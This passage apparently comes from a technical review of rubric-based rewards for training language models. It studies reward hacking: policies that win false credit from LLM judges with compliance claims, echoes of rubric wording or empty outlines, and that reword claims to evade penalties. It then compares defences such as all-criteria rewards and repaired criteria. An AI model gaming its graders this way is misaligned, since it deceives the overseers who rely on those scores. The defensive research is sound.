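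How well such a rule deters compliance claims depends on how the reward combines the criteria. Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria and an answer meets five. With a ninth criterion against self-evaluation, an answer without self-evaluation scores 6/9, or 0.67. If the answer instead claims compliance and the judge wrongly credits it with the other three criteria, it fails the ninth but scores 8/9, or 0.89. Under this kind of average, compliance claims raise the score whenever they gain at least two false credits.

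He and colleagues instead give a reward of 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. An answer with the same compliance claims then earns nothing because it fails the ninth criterion.

Requiring every criterion also makes partial echoes less profitable when there is no rule against them. Suppose the judge accepts each of the three echoes with a probability of 0.3, independently. The expected rewards would be:

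average of eight criteria: (5 + 3 × 0.3) / 8 ≈ 0.74, up from 0.63 without the echoes

all eight must hold: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03, up from 0

However, the judge's errors may not be independent. If one general claim, such as "This response meets every requirement", has a 0.3 chance of winning all three credits at once, it raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.3 under the all-must-hold rule, but by only 0.11 under the average. The all-must-hold rule therefore discourages partial echoes but could encourage general claims, unless the rubric also penalizes them.

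The rule also penalises good answers. A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of met criteria would pass a perfect answer on all eight criteria only about 78% of the time. On hard questions, every answer in a group may miss at least one criterion, so all of them score 0 and the group provides no training signal.

He et al. compared three rewards on their own benchmark of 1,645 conversations with human-written instructions and rubrics. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every criterion.

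| Training reward | Complex instructions in one message | Instructions from earlier messages | Instructions in the system prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Every criterion must hold | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The reward that required every criterion to be met had the best average, but partial credit scored 8 points higher on instructions from earlier messages. The mixed reward's three scores average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, so it may have done worst. The benchmark also favours the first reward, because it too requires every criterion to be met. These results measure how well the models followed instructions, and the researchers did not count compliance claims under each reward.

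A less drastic option is to apply the rule to small groups of related criteria. For example, a rubric could offer 9 points for stating that auto-ionization is endothermic and explaining how this changes the pH, but none for doing only one. Copying the fact alone would then earn nothing. The judge should still mark the two parts separately, and ordinary code should combine the verdicts. Writing them as one criterion would bring back the risk of full credit for the first part alone.

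### Penalties for copied words

Another possible solution is to deduct marks when an answer contains many of the rubric's words. None of the training projects described here does this, and a worked example suggests why.

The criterion "derives the pH of pure water at 50 °C from the ionization constant" has seven content terms: *derives*, *pH*, *pure*, *water*, *50 °C*, *ionization* and *constant*. The echo "This response derives the pH of pure water at 50 °C from the ionization constant" contains all seven, so its overlap is 1.0.

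A correct answer might be: "At 50 °C, the ionization constant of water is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. In pure water, the concentrations of hydrogen and hydroxide ions are equal, so each is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ and the pH is 6.6." It contains every term except *derives*, for an overlap of 6/7, or 0.86. A penalty that starts at 0.8 would therefore apply to both this answer and the echo. "The requested value has been worked out in full from first principles" has no overlap and would not be penalised, even though it is as empty as the echo.

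Ignoring technical terms would help the correct answer, but it would leave little of this criterion to compare. Counting only long runs of identical words would also spare the correct answer, but a policy could then avoid the penalty by paraphrasing. The penalty makes even less sense when a criterion states the answer, because a correct answer will naturally use some of the same words. Overlap is more useful as a quick way to select answers for closer inspection, like the keyword search used by Wang and colleagues, because a false alarm then leads to another marking instead of a lower score.

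### Repairing criteria that empty answers satisfy

Sometimes the wording of a criterion is the main problem. Roy and colleagues repair criteria using cases where a judge's score was right, wrong or unstable, including high-scoring answers written by an attacker. A language model proposes changes from a fixed list of seven kinds of edit:

| Edit | Original criterion | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Do-not-reward clause | The response is well structured | Give no credit for lists or headings that add no content |
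| False-positive anchor | Demonstrates expertise | Listing terms without applying them does not count |
| Observable wording | Shows good reasoning | States assumptions, derives intermediate steps and draws conclusions that follow |
| Score cap | Rates factual accuracy from 1 to 5 | Give at most 2 if a claim is verifiably false |
| Separate criteria | Helpful, accurate and safe | Split into three criteria |
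| Applicability condition | Provides complete code | Score 0 if the question doesn't ask for code |
| No compensation | Averages several parts | Require the essential part before counting the others |

The first three are the most relevant to echoing. The second, for instance, is a rule against keyword stuffing. To keep the criteria from filling up with exceptions, Roy and colleagues limit each repaired criterion to 150 words and two clauses against gaming. They accept a repair only if it lowers the Verified Fool Rate on a separate set of cases without reducing agreement between judges by more than a chosen amount.

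The repairs lowered the rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, fell slightly from 0.531 to 0.519. When the researchers stopped trying to preserve agreement, the rate fell further, to 29.9%, but agreement dropped to 0.488. The benefit ranged from 6.5 to 15.9 percentage points, depending on which collection of preferences had supplied the criteria.

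The repairs don't seem to have made the judges much worse at recognizing good answers. Judges picked the answer people preferred 65.0% of the time with the original criteria and 64.9% after the first set of repairs. The attacks were not limited to echoing, so the improvement against them can't be credited to better detection of echoes.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric for each question before training begins. One model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes its flaw. If the judge gives the answer full marks, another model, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, decides whether the flaw is real and serious. A repair model changes the rubric only if it is. The system keeps the change if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid requirements remain. It runs for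 up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Their repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. The number of criteria hardly changed (it rose from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric on one test set), so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

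When the attacker only described possible faults, without writing out a bad answer, and the repair model acted on those descriptions, average accuracy fell to 71.7%. On a set of difficult chat questions, accuracy was 69.1%, below the 74.7% for unrepaired rubrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed faults can penalize valid answers.

Training with the repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The evidence that they reduced reward hacking is indirect. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the best rival method won slightly more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions (40.0% against 39.6%). After a correction for answer length, the policy trained on repaired rubrics was ahead, 33.6% to 31.9%. This suggests that less of its success came from length, but the researchers did not measure echoing.

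Their method also requires each criterion to state the facts and values needed to mark it, so many criteria that would only have described the answer now state it. "Gives a pH of about 6.6" is easier for a judge to check than "derives the pH", and harder to satisfy with an empty claim. But the rubric then contains more of the answer, so a leak does more damage.

### What each measure catches and costs

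The table compares the measures. Its entries on good answers at risk are mostly inferred from how each measure works, because few of the studies counted unfair penalties.

| Measure | What it catches best | Extra cost | Good answers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring claims and requiring quotations | Compliance claims and answer outlines | A longer reply from the judge for every criterion | Answers whose evidence is spread across many lines |
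| Separate scores and a reader model | Missing content, however the answer words its claims | Extra scores, a bank of questions and a second model | Correct answers that the reader misunderstands |
| A criterion against self-evaluation | Obvious self-praise | One more criterion | Answers that report a genuine check |
| An overlap penalty | Word-for-word copying | Almost none | Answers that need the same technical terms |
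| Repaired criteria | Weaknesses that an attacker has found | Several model calls per rubric, before training | Valid approaches that the new wording excludes |
| Requiring every criterion | Partial echoes | None | Nearly complete answers, or complete ones that the judge misreads once |

The first two measures check for content, so they don't need a list of forbidden phrases and are more likely to catch unfamiliar echoes. They are also the most expensive to run throughout training. A developer could save money by applying them only to answers flagged by a cheaper search, but echoes that the search missed would keep their credit.

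### Learning to avoid a penalty

When a penalty discourages one kind of text, reinforcement learning may find another way to get the same credit. If a rule penalises "This response meets the rubric criteria", a policy could write "Each point has now been addressed in full", or put the claim in a heading. Yang and colleagues raise a similar concern about rubrics that stay fixed throughout training, although they did not test it.

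Roy and colleagues provide some evidence from outside training. Their attacker read the repaired criteria, and more than a third of its attempts still succeeded. A policy in training normally can't read the rubric, but it can make far more attempts.

A rule against one shortcut may also miss another. One of the students that Wang and colleagues trained wrote answer outlines, and a search for phrases such as "meets the rubric criteria" would have missed many of them. That student was not responding to a penalty, though, so its outlines don't prove that a policy would switch shortcuts to avoid a penalty.

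Fan and Yoon's results offer a reason to keep revising criteria as the policy changes. They trained a new model from the start with a fixed rubric, the final one from an earlier run in which the criteria had changed during training. This recovered only 5.0% of the full method's improvement on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on the dental benchmark. On HealthBench-Hard, the new model scored 9.04, lower than the 10.56 of a model trained in the ordinary way with a fixed judge. Criteria written to correct a policy's late mistakes may be poor guidance early in training. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since each setting was run only once, and Fan and Yoon did not look for evasion in this experiment.

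A direct test would train one policy with a fixed rule against compliance claims and another with the evidence requirement. Reference judges would then look for any false credit, including credit for phrases the rule doesn't cover. If the fixed rule only changed the wording of the claims, the first policy would make fewer forbidden claims but receive just as much false credit.
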